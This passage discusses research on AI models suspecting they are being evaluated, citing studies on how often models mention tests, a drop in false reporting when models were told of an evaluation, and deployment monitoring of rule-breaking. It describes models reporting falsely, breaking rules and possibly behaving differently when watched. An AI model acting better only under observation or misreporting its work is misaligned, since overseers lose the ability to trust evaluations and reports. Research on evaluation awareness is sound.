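Models often suspect that researchers are testing them. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models frequently mentioned this possibility in their reasoning in many of the test situations. By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

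A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that thinks a fine is imaginary has no reason to avoid the fine, and may treat the situation as a story. But a model that expects its developers to retrain it for cheating has a reason to behave well. When Qi and colleagues told models about the evaluation, false reporting in one set of tasks fell from 32.4% to 25.4%, though the effect varied between repeated runs. The better an AI weighs costs, the more reason it has to behave differently in tests and in situations where misconduct could succeed.

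Records of ordinary use avoid some of this problem. Anthropic monitored its models and reports that they broke rules in fewer than 0.01% of completions. It says this rule-breaking was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. But the company did not vary the costs or the chance of being caught, so we cannot tell from its records whether either restrained the models.
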